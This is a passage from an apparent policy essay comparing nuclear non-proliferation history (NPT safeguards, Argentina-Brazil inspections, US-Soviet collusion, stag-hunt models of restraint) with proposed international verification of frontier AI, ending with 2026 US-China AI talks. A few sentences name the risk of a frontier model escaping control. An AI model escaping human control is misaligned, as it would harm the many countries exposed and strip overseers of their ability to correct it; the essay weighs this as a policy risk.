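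As early as 1968, the American lawyer Mason Willrich wrote that checking the NPT's entire ban would require access to any suspicious place, and that many countries would probably not accept a treaty that allowed this. Roehrlich concludes that the talks in Vienna partly renegotiated the NPT and limited its force. She also notes that the committee deleted the definition of "verification" from its glossary, which left later governments to argue about what the word required.

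The inspected states did not win everything, however. The model agreement kept special inspections and did not limit safeguards to declared material, so the agency could argue in the 1990s that it already had the authority to look for undeclared material. It used this authority when it asked to see North Korea's waste stores.

Stricter inspection rules might have revealed less overall. If West Germany and Japan had stayed out, the IAEA would have had no comprehensive view of two of the countries that worried their neighbours most. Wider access at declared sites would not have led inspectors to Tarmiya, which Iraq never declared. The more avoidable mistake was relying on routine inspections without building a regular way to look beyond declared sites. An AI agreement could limit inspectors to certain rooms in declared data centres for the same good reasons, but from the start it would need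 a separate way to find undeclared chips.

### A bargain between two classes

The NPT's larger bargain lay behind the dispute over inspectors. Most countries renounced the bomb and accepted inspection in return for two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to help one another obtain it. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

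The non-nuclear countries had asked for much more. Ozga lists proposals to stop making weapons, ban tests and reduce existing stocks. A draft of March 1968 mentioned talks on a complete test ban, but the final Article VI names no specific measure and sets no date. India, which never joined the treaty, complained that a "mere declaration of good intent" was not a credible commitment. The weaker states also wanted binding promises of protection against nuclear attack, but received only limited statements from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

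The states under inspection had more influence over the IAEA. In 1970 its members agreed to enlarge the Board from 25 seats to 34, after countries without nuclear weapons had asked for wider representation. The Board now has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board chooses 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear industries, and the full membership elects the rest for two-year terms with a regional balance. Germany and Japan, like the nuclear-weapon states, are on the Board almost permanently, while small countries with no reactors have to wait their turn. No member has a veto. In 1999 members agreed to expand the Board to 43, but more than two decades later too few had ratified the change.

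The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its parties had to decide how long to extend it. This gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, and a few wanted to keep it by renewing the treaty for fixed periods. But in May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. In return, the non-nuclear states received a stronger review process, a programme of disarmament steps that included a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Diplomats finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created.

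The nuclear-weapon states have made real reductions. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. But New START has expired, and in March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal, according to Perry World House. Many governments had stopped waiting for disarmament long before then, and in July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. It took effect in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

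None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty removes the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and most of the world's governments had a say in it, but it gives inspectors no access to weapons bases. Its parties mostly undertake to keep the IAEA safeguards they already have, and it does not require the Additional Protocol. States can write fair rules without the consent of those they most want to restrain, but they need that consent to verify compliance.

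### The 2026 Review Conference

Every five years the parties meet to review the treaty, and they normally try to agree on a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, 2022 and on 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft forward for adoption, because he saw there was no consensus.

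A very important reason, Viet said, was a sentence in paragraph 15 stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to be named and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The two countries had clashed since the first day, when the United States opposed Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. According to Perry World House, Viet had already cut the text to the treaty's most basic principles, so there was little left to trade.

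Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, instead told Chernenko (2026), in *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, that American and Israeli actions and wider political disputes were to blame for the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of single regional issues causing deadlock and argues that review conferences should not focus on them. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

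In each of the three failures, a nuclear-weapon state was on one side of the decisive dispute, so the failures were not a revolt by the states without nuclear weapons. Slow disarmament remains a grievance, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, finds persistent divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. But resentment of the bargain did not block the final document. The failure also left every party's legal duties in place, and IAEA inspections do not depend on a final document.

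### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil refused to join the NPT for decades, partly because it divides states into two classes, and both secretly learned to enrich uranium. Fischer notes that Brazilian engineers reportedly gained useful experience from a technology that West Germany had sold under safeguards, and used that experience in a parallel programme that nobody inspected.

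The rivalry eased after military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two presidents toured each other's nuclear plants, including enrichment plants that had been secret. In July 1991 their governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement under which both agencies inspect and each draws its own conclusions. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

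This sequence fits premise 4 well. Two countries that had rejected an unequal treaty accepted safeguards just as broad once they had designed a reciprocal system, and they let the IAEA inspect alongside it. But the political change came first. Elected governments that no longer expected to fight each other had less to hide and wanted foreign technology and credit, so they might have accepted some other form of inspection. ABACC probably made the safeguards easier to defend at home, but with only one case, we cannot separate its effect from those of democracy and better relations.

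### Brazil and the Additional Protocol

Brazil is a harder case for the view that participation produces openness. It took part in the committee that drafted the Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997, which was open to every IAEA member, but it has refused to sign the protocol. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials also argue that Brazil already accepts a second set of inspectors, from ABACC, which few other countries do.

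Brazil also has secrets to protect. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect its technology. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors check the material without a full view of the machines. Brazil's navy is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. INFCIRC/153 lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that does not involve explosives. Countries interested in nuclear-powered ships obtained this provision in 1971. The state must agree on arrangements with the IAEA but need not disclose military secrets.

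Brazil probably has both fairness and secrecy in mind in staying outside the protocol, though outsiders can find it hard to tell a complaint about fairness from a convenient excuse. If fairness were its only reason, real disarmament should change its mind, but nobody has been able to observe that. Secrecy alone would not easily explain why Brazil lets Argentine inspectors into the same plants. Taking part in the drafting evidently did not overcome either motive. Brazil's cooperation with ABACC does not fill the gap, because ABACC has no equivalent of the protocol's wider access.

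### An unequal treaty that has lasted

The NPT's history is a serious objection to premise 4. The treaty has divided its members into two classes since 1970, yet nearly every country has joined and only one has announced its withdrawal. If states have tolerated this inequality for more than half a century, a fair say in the rules looks desirable but hardly necessary.

The NPT was less one-sided than its division into nuclear and non-nuclear states suggests. The inspected states could not abolish the nuclear powers' privileges, but they helped write the safeguards that applied to their own plants, and the most important of them ratified the treaty only afterwards. The treaty's survival is therefore evidence that states can live with unequal obligations when they have influenced how inspectors enforce them, but it does not show whether states would accept rules that the powerful simply imposed.

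States also stay in the treaty for reasons unrelated to fairness. A country that dislikes the treaty may still be glad that it restrains a neighbour, and leaving would alarm suppliers and allies. These reasons keep countries in the treaty, but they less often persuade them to accept new duties. Brazil and Egypt have both refused the Additional Protocol, and Egypt cites Israel's position outside the NPT. The IAEA has had to ask each country separately to accept its post-Iraq powers, and countries that feel cheated can decline without breaking any rule.

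The objection is strongest for countries in a position like that of Egypt or Brazil, which might likewise stay in an AI agreement they considered unfair. It applies much less to the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI. Both belong to the NPT's privileged class of nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty has never required either to admit an inspector.

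## How nuclear agreements dealt with rivals and with allies

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together in the middle of the Cold War, mainly to restrain other countries, including their own allies. They limited their own arsenals in separate treaties, and China stayed out of the NPT for nearly 24 years. This history only partly supports the argument, often made by people who want the United States and China to agree on AI, that nuclear institutions worked because they included rivals.

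### How Washington and Moscow wrote the NPT

By the early 1960s both superpowers wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but an American plan for NATO was an obstacle. In December 1960 the United States proposed a *multilateral force*, a nuclear fleet that would belong to the alliance. It would have started with five American submarines carrying Polaris missiles, with coded switches to keep the American president in sole control (Selezneva, 2025, *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*). Washington hoped that a share in the fleet would discourage European allies from building their own bombs.

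West Germany was the only strong supporter of the planned fleet. The Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in 1941, would not tolerate any West German access to nuclear weapons. It objected even more strongly in 1964, when the United States revealed that crews from several countries would run the fleet, because German sailors would then work next to the missiles.

In August 1965 the United States proposed a treaty that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a country without them. Soviet diplomats objected that this wording would still allow a multilateral nuclear fleet. The Soviet draft, a month later, banned giving such countries any part in owning, controlling or using nuclear weapons, even through an alliance. That would also have threatened NATO's existing arrangements, under which the United States kept nuclear bombs in West Germany and other allied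 countries.

The United States could give up the fleet more easily than those arrangements. The Pentagon thought the fleet redundant, France pressed West Germany not to join, and by 1966 the US Senate was clearly unwilling to let American weapons go to such a force. President Johnson dropped the idea in early 1967. The allies instead got the Nuclear Planning Group, in which they could discuss nuclear policy without having control of the weapons. The American concession removed the main obstacle to the treaty, but Washington gave up little because the plan was already failing.

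In autumn 1966, three American and three Soviet diplomats met in New York to work on the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons. Moscow wanted the ban to name military alliances, which President Johnson would not accept. They settled on a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out giving weapons to an alliance. On the American reading, it still permitted the American bombs in West Germany, because they remained in the custody of American troops and so had not been transferred. Soviet diplomats answered that a one-sided interpretation could not bind them, but they did not press the objection.

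In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They left the inspection article blank because of the dispute over Euratom, and submitted a joint text in March 1968. Vague wording on weapons transfers made agreement possible, though since 2014 Russia has claimed that NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements violate the treaty. Both sides could accept the ambiguity partly because the NPT has no procedure for checking whether a nuclear-weapon state has transferred weapons, so no inspector had to apply the wording. An AI agreement with inspectors would need wording that both sides interpret the same way.

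### Why two enemies colluded

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain this cooperation by combining two older theories. One describes the NPT as a grand bargain that most countries accept willingly, because they would rather live without the bomb than among neighbours who have it. The other describes it as a cartel through which the superpowers force everyone else to go without. Coe and Vaynman think neither theory is enough on its own, because some countries want the bomb whatever their neighbours do and have to be coerced, but the superpowers can coerce only a few. In their account, the bargain keeps the number of countries that need coercing small, and the coercion assures the willing countries that their neighbours will not acquire the bomb while they go without.

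The superpowers also have to act together. If the United States cut off a friendly country for seeking a bomb, the Soviet Union could gain a partner by helping it, so each needs to know that the other will not take advantage. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' experience with newly nuclear allies. France, which tested a bomb in 1960, defied the United States within NATO, and China fell out with the Soviet Union before testing one in 1964. Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or obey the treaty. Unlike earlier studies, their theory implies that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

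In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of scholarly reviews of the thesis, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that France and China mattered so much. He thinks Moscow's main concern was always Germany, and that both superpowers had to stabilise Europe once each could devastate the other. The drafting history supports him on Germany, since Soviet objections centred on West German access to the fleet.

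The superpowers also failed to collude against China, the most important newcomer. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action against the Chinese programme. In 1964, Selezneva writes, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked for permission to offer concessions on the multilateral force if the Soviets would help keep China from getting the bomb. China tested its first bomb that October. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and got no encouragement. Collusion worked better against countries that depended on one of the superpowers.

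### Guarantees and pressure on allies

West Germany relied on the United States for its defence and had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. But it was reluctant to give up access to them permanently without Soviet movement on German reunification, according to a declassified American paper in the National Security Archive. In December 1966 its ambassador in Washington, Heinrich Knappstein, worried that the draft non-proliferation treaty would foreclose "all of the available options for participation in nuclear defense" (Wilson Center, *Memorandum of Conversation with West German Ambassador Heinrich Knappstein*, 1966). In 1967 an American official preparing a reply to such complaints wrote that Washington was "victimized by our previous record" of supporting German interests, in a document also held by the National Security Archive.

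The United States kept its troops in West Germany and gave the country a permanent seat in the Nuclear Planning Group. Still, West Germany did not sign the NPT until November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, so the change of government probably mattered too, along with American protection and pressure.

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee doubted that the rest would stay, so he started secret nuclear weapons work and arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials threatened to withhold loans for a power reactor and warned that the alliance was at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in early 1976.

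Ratifying the NPT in 1970 did not stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons work, which had begun after China's first test. The United States made Taiwan stop in the late 1970s. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant, defected with evidence that the work had resumed, and American pressure led Taiwan to shut down its main research reactor.

The effect of the guarantees is harder to judge. South Korea began its programme when American protection looked less certain, which suggests that protection had helped to restrain it. But the United States could threaten to withdraw protection only from countries that had it, so the effect of the guarantee is hard to separate from that of the pressure. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the Maddux and Macdonald forum, wonders how much West Germany and South Korea were restrained by the American promise itself and how much by American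 troops.

Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats proliferation as many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. Verdier shows that superpowers can control such rivalries with a suitable mix of threats and bribes. If Washington and Beijing limited frontier training, each would similarly have to keep its partners from taking over the work. The United States could influence its partners by offering or withholding advanced chips and models. This would work best on countries that depend on American technology and less well on the Netherlands or Taiwan, which supply essential parts of it.

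### How China came to join

In the late 1960s China denounced the NPT as a plot by the two superpowers to protect their monopoly, which is close to how Coe and Vaynman describe it. China's opposition softened gradually as it opened its economy and began to want foreign reactors. China joined the IAEA in 1984, announced in August 1991 that it would join the NPT, and did so in March 1992, five months before France. It had been diplomatically isolated since the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and had reason to look cooperative. France had also announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

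China gave up little by joining the NPT. Because it had tested a bomb before 1967, it entered as a nuclear-weapon state and kept its arsenal. It promised not to help others get the bomb and accepted the same vague duty to negotiate disarmament as every other member. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an AI agreement that puts it permanently in second place. China's decision to join the NPT is consistent with this, since the treaty recognised it as one of five nuclear-weapon states.

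American officials believed that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, when it had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had made no treaty promise to withhold such help. Even after China joined, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for uranium centrifuges in the mid-1990s. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards.

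### The three countries that never joined

India, Israel and Pakistan chose not to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its rules also made it harder for them to join later. India refused to sign in 1968, partly because China had the bomb and the treaty offered no firm path to disarmament. The treaty recognises only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so after its first test in 1974, India could join only by giving up the bomb. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

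India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the damage went beyond the three arsenals they built. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of which belonged to the treaty at the time.

Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work the Maddux and Macdonald forum also reviews, studied how the United States responded to the nuclear programmes of Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States tried to prevent the programmes, and when that failed it pressed the three countries to conceal their weapons and not to test them. It sometimes put other priorities first. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan an important partner, Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said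 of the American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual ban on trade with countries that do not accept full safeguards. This gave India much of what members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty receive, although it had not joined. Admitting India, Pakistan and Israel to the treaty as nuclear-weapon states would have rewarded latecomers even more openly and given other countries a reason to build bombs. Leaving them outside was one drawback of a firm cut-off. The members of an AI agreement that gave special rights only to today's leaders would face the same choice between admitting latecomers and leaving them outside as soon as a third country could train comparable models.

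### What each model implies for the United States and China

On 1 July 1968, the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the superpowers would also discuss limits on their own missiles. Selezneva notes that a task force he set up in 1964 had recommended both the treaty and the talks. The two remained separate, however. The NPT capped neither superpower's arsenal, and the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled over the next two decades. Limits on missiles came in bilateral treaties, beginning with SALT in 1972, and the two sides checked each other's compliance without the IAEA.

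If the United States and China copied the NPT, they would cooperate to keep the most dangerous AI from everyone else, for example by restricting chip exports and the release of model weights. Both might want this, since neither benefits if terrorists can use such models. But according to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, although fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers form a cartel, suppliers find it harder to cooperate when competition between great powers intensifies. The United States currently restricts chip sales to China itself, and Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that China's open release of capable models hurts leading American companies.

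Coe and Vaynman built their theory for a world of two superpowers, and Julia Macdonald asks in the review forum whether China would share the Soviet interest in collusion. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that nuclear cooperation would still serve the United States, China and Russia. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) judged the near-term prospects for such cooperation dim because of Russian and Chinese behaviour. Even if the United States and China colluded successfully over AI, their own frontier models would remain unrestrained.

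If two rival powers copied the bilateral nuclear treaties, each would limit its own AI training in exchange for limits on the other. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on both global and bilateral arms control. The NPT helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons, and a global framework could do the same for dangerous uses of AI. McNamara recommends that the great powers take reciprocal steps, based on a Cold War idea in which one side makes a small concession and invites the other to match it.

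The superpowers restrained other countries' nuclear weapons before their own. They felt able to wait because each thought its own arsenal deterred an attack. If the main danger from AI is that a frontier model escapes control, much of the risk lies in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two countries would have to come first.

### When restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint is irrational for each country. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with nuclear weapons. A country loses 1 point by building them, but if it builds them alone, it also takes 2 points from its rival. If both build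 them, each only loses 1 point.

AI changes the game if a race also endangers the racers. Suppose that racing by either country or both creates a 4% chance of a disaster that would cost each country 50 points. Each then expects to lose another 0.04 × 50 = 2 points whenever anyone races. The figures are invented, and each pair gives the American result first:

| Outcome | No shared danger | With shared danger |
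|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the United States races | 1, −2 | −1, −4 |
| Only China races | −2, 1 | −4, −1 |
| Both race | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |

Without the shared danger, a country does better to race whatever its rival does. With the danger, it does better to hold back if its rival holds back (0 against −1) and to race if its rival races (−3 against −4). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and a mutual race can both last, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

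Which one a country should choose depends on its confidence in the other. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back and d the expected loss from the shared danger. Restraint gains d − 1 points if the rival also holds back and loses 1 point if it does not, so restraint pays when

p × (d − 1) ≥ (1 − p) × 1, or p ≥ 1/d

With d = 2, each side must be at least 50% confident. Verification helps by raising this confidence, p. But if a government puts the chance of disaster at 1% instead of 4%, d falls to 0.5 and no amount of confidence is enough. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous the two governments think racing is, and on whether each believes the other agrees.

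Other analysts reach different results with different assumptions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single encounter between the two countries. In this model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that a pause can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions. It treats the question of whether those conditions hold today separately.

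Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give the United States another reason to hold back. Rivals that see American AI as a severe enough threat may take extreme preventive action, even if the breakthrough they fear is not technically possible. The Soviet Union's 1969 enquiry about striking China shows that a nuclear power can at least consider such action against a rising rival.

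### A lead that lasts

The most serious objection to restraint is that whoever wins the race may stay ahead permanently. Suppose the prize for racing alone in the example is 20 points instead of 2. A side that races against a restrained rival then gets 20 − 1 − 2 = 17 points, and the restrained side loses 22. Despite the shared danger, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, and each side does better by racing even if it fully trusts the other to show restraint.

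A March 2025 article in Lawfare argues that a close race is a reason for a truce, because if both countries obtained transformative AI at about the same time, neither could use it to dominate the other. According to another Lawfare article, a lead would probably not last, because rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI. Dodge and Hochberg oppose arms control for AI, but their view that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models supports this point.

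Rivals have stayed close so far by copying each other, but that may change if AI takes over AI research. A developer could then keep its best model secret and use it to improve faster than others could copy. That possibility makes a lead more tempting, but it also makes a race more dangerous.

### A rival that signs in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an AI treaty and break it. They argue that American courts would enforce the treaty at home while the Communist Party made sure nobody in China obeyed it. China is also behind in important areas, so it would gain from slowing everyone else while it sped up. They think inspectors could not prevent this, because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns.

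History gives some support to the concern that states will cheat on agreements. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in 1975 and secretly ran an enormous programme to make them, but that treaty had no inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, which had many, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. The possibility of cheating is therefore a stronger argument against unverified promises than against every agreement. The versatility of AI models is also mainly an argument against rules on how people use AI. It is a weaker argument against limits on large training runs, which need chips and data centres that monitors can at least partly observe.

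According to *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), whether an American laboratory is secretly continuing restricted work matters as much as whether China is complying. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks an agreement can work without trust. The two governments would agree on warning signs in advance rather than negotiate a general speed limit. These signs could include a sudden rise in computing or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If they showed danger growing faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would have to slow or stop.

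Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that compliance pays. The example shows how the two work together. Suppose a successful cheat gains the 17 points above, while one caught in time loses the 1 point it spent and pays a penalty F. If monitors catch a cheat with probability q, cheating does not pay when

(1 − q) × 17 ≤ q × (1 + F)

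Monitors must catch at least 85% of attempts if the penalty is 2 points, but only 50% if it is 16. Trade sanctions could serve as the penalty, but the threat deters only if the country making it would accept the damage to its own economy.

Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) is optimistic that governments can verify, report and audit constraints on frontier AI, but some of Wagman's warning signs are harder to check than others. Monitors could measure a jump in computing with meters in data centres. Automated research is harder to assess, and METR found much of the evidence on it ambiguous even with extensive access to a willing company. A rival government could dispute such evidence for months while the work continued.

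## Who has a say in international rules on AI

A limit on frontier AI would bind the United States and China first, because the leading developers are there. It would also bind the developers, whose models, logs and staff inspectors would need access to. TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, Nvidia and China's own chip makers would have to report what they sell. Countries that host data centres for foreign customers would have to admit monitors or hand over records. Some of these hosts are already subject to rules they did not write. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

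Most countries train no frontier models and make no advanced chips. They would have little to declare under an AI verification agreement, but an engineered pathogen or a model that escaped control could harm them as much as anyone.

### Two different claims to a voice

Those who must comply with international AI rules have a practical claim to a say in them, because nobody can verify their compliance with an agreement they reject. Countries that only bear the risk have a moral claim, because others are exposing them to danger without their consent. These countries have much less to bargain with, since they have no data centres to offer to close.

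Countries that develop AI and countries that only use it may also want different rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run is worth 2 points to the developer's country and 0.2 points to a country that only uses the model, and that each would lose 50 points in a disaster. The developer's country can expect a net benefit as long as the chance of disaster is below 2/50, or 4%. For the other country, the limit is 0.2/50, or 0.4%. Two developer countries that consulted only each other could therefore agree on a rule that allowed ten times the risk other countries would accept. Even if they verified compliance perfectly, the rest of the world would still have a good reason to object. Such a gap appears whenever the benefits of AI are more concentrated than its dangers.

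Laboratories and chip makers need a say in how compliance is checked, because they know which records exist and which inspections would expose their secrets. That knowledge gives them no special right to decide how much danger other people should live with. Countries with no AI industry have as strong a claim as any to a say in that decision, though they often have little to contribute to the design of the checks.

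Some countries belong to both groups. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and its prime minister signed the September 2026 call for controls on frontier AI.

### The forums and what they can see

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. The fourth took place in New Delhi a year later. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that outside these summits, on 9 November 2026, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share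 warnings about serious incidents.

Government institutes that test AI models set up an international network in November 2024. The ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluation reports, so other countries lost access to even its public findings.

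The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts to summarise existing research, and a Global Dialogue in which every member state can take part. The United States voted against the list of experts in February 2026. By then, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington research institute, calls it Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on the AI supply chain. At the organisation's launch, Xi Jinping promoted openness and called for AI to stay under human control.

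The September 2026 call came from Norway and Finland. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited Canada's Mark Carney by text message and had an answer within ten minutes. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments to report serious incidents to one another. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds. Leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed at the launch.

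Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was not among those first signatories. On 30 November his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the African Union, so the compact could bring the two main developers together with governments that speak for countries at risk.

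| Forum | Members | Powers | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | Governments, companies and researchers | Non-binding statements and pledges | Whatever participants choose to share |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Joint work on testing methods | Some members test unreleased models if companies agree |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN member states | Reports and discussion | Mainly published research |
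| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join China's initiative | Cooperation on development and rules | China's proposal included no right to inspect laboratories |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Exchange of views and warnings | Whatever each side chooses to report |
| September 2026 call | Over 30 countries by October; neither the US nor China at the launch | Recommendations | None |
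| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Still to be negotiated | Independent checks are one of its aims |

None of these bodies can enter a laboratory without its owner's consent. The institutes see the most, but only with the permission of the companies they test. Bodies with more members tend to see less, partly because of trust. A company is more willing to show an unreleased model to a few testers with security clearances than to 190 governments, some of which would want to steal it.

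### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

American and Chinese diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and in Lima later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel ended mainly because generalist diplomats and security officials ran it without support from institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Presidents Trump and Xi restarted talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

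China's commerce ministry said the first round of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said China had agreed to the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this announcement with the Chinese version, which refers to AI throughout. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other. CBS News concluded in *Trump and Xi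 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, hoped for more from November and expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to remarks covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

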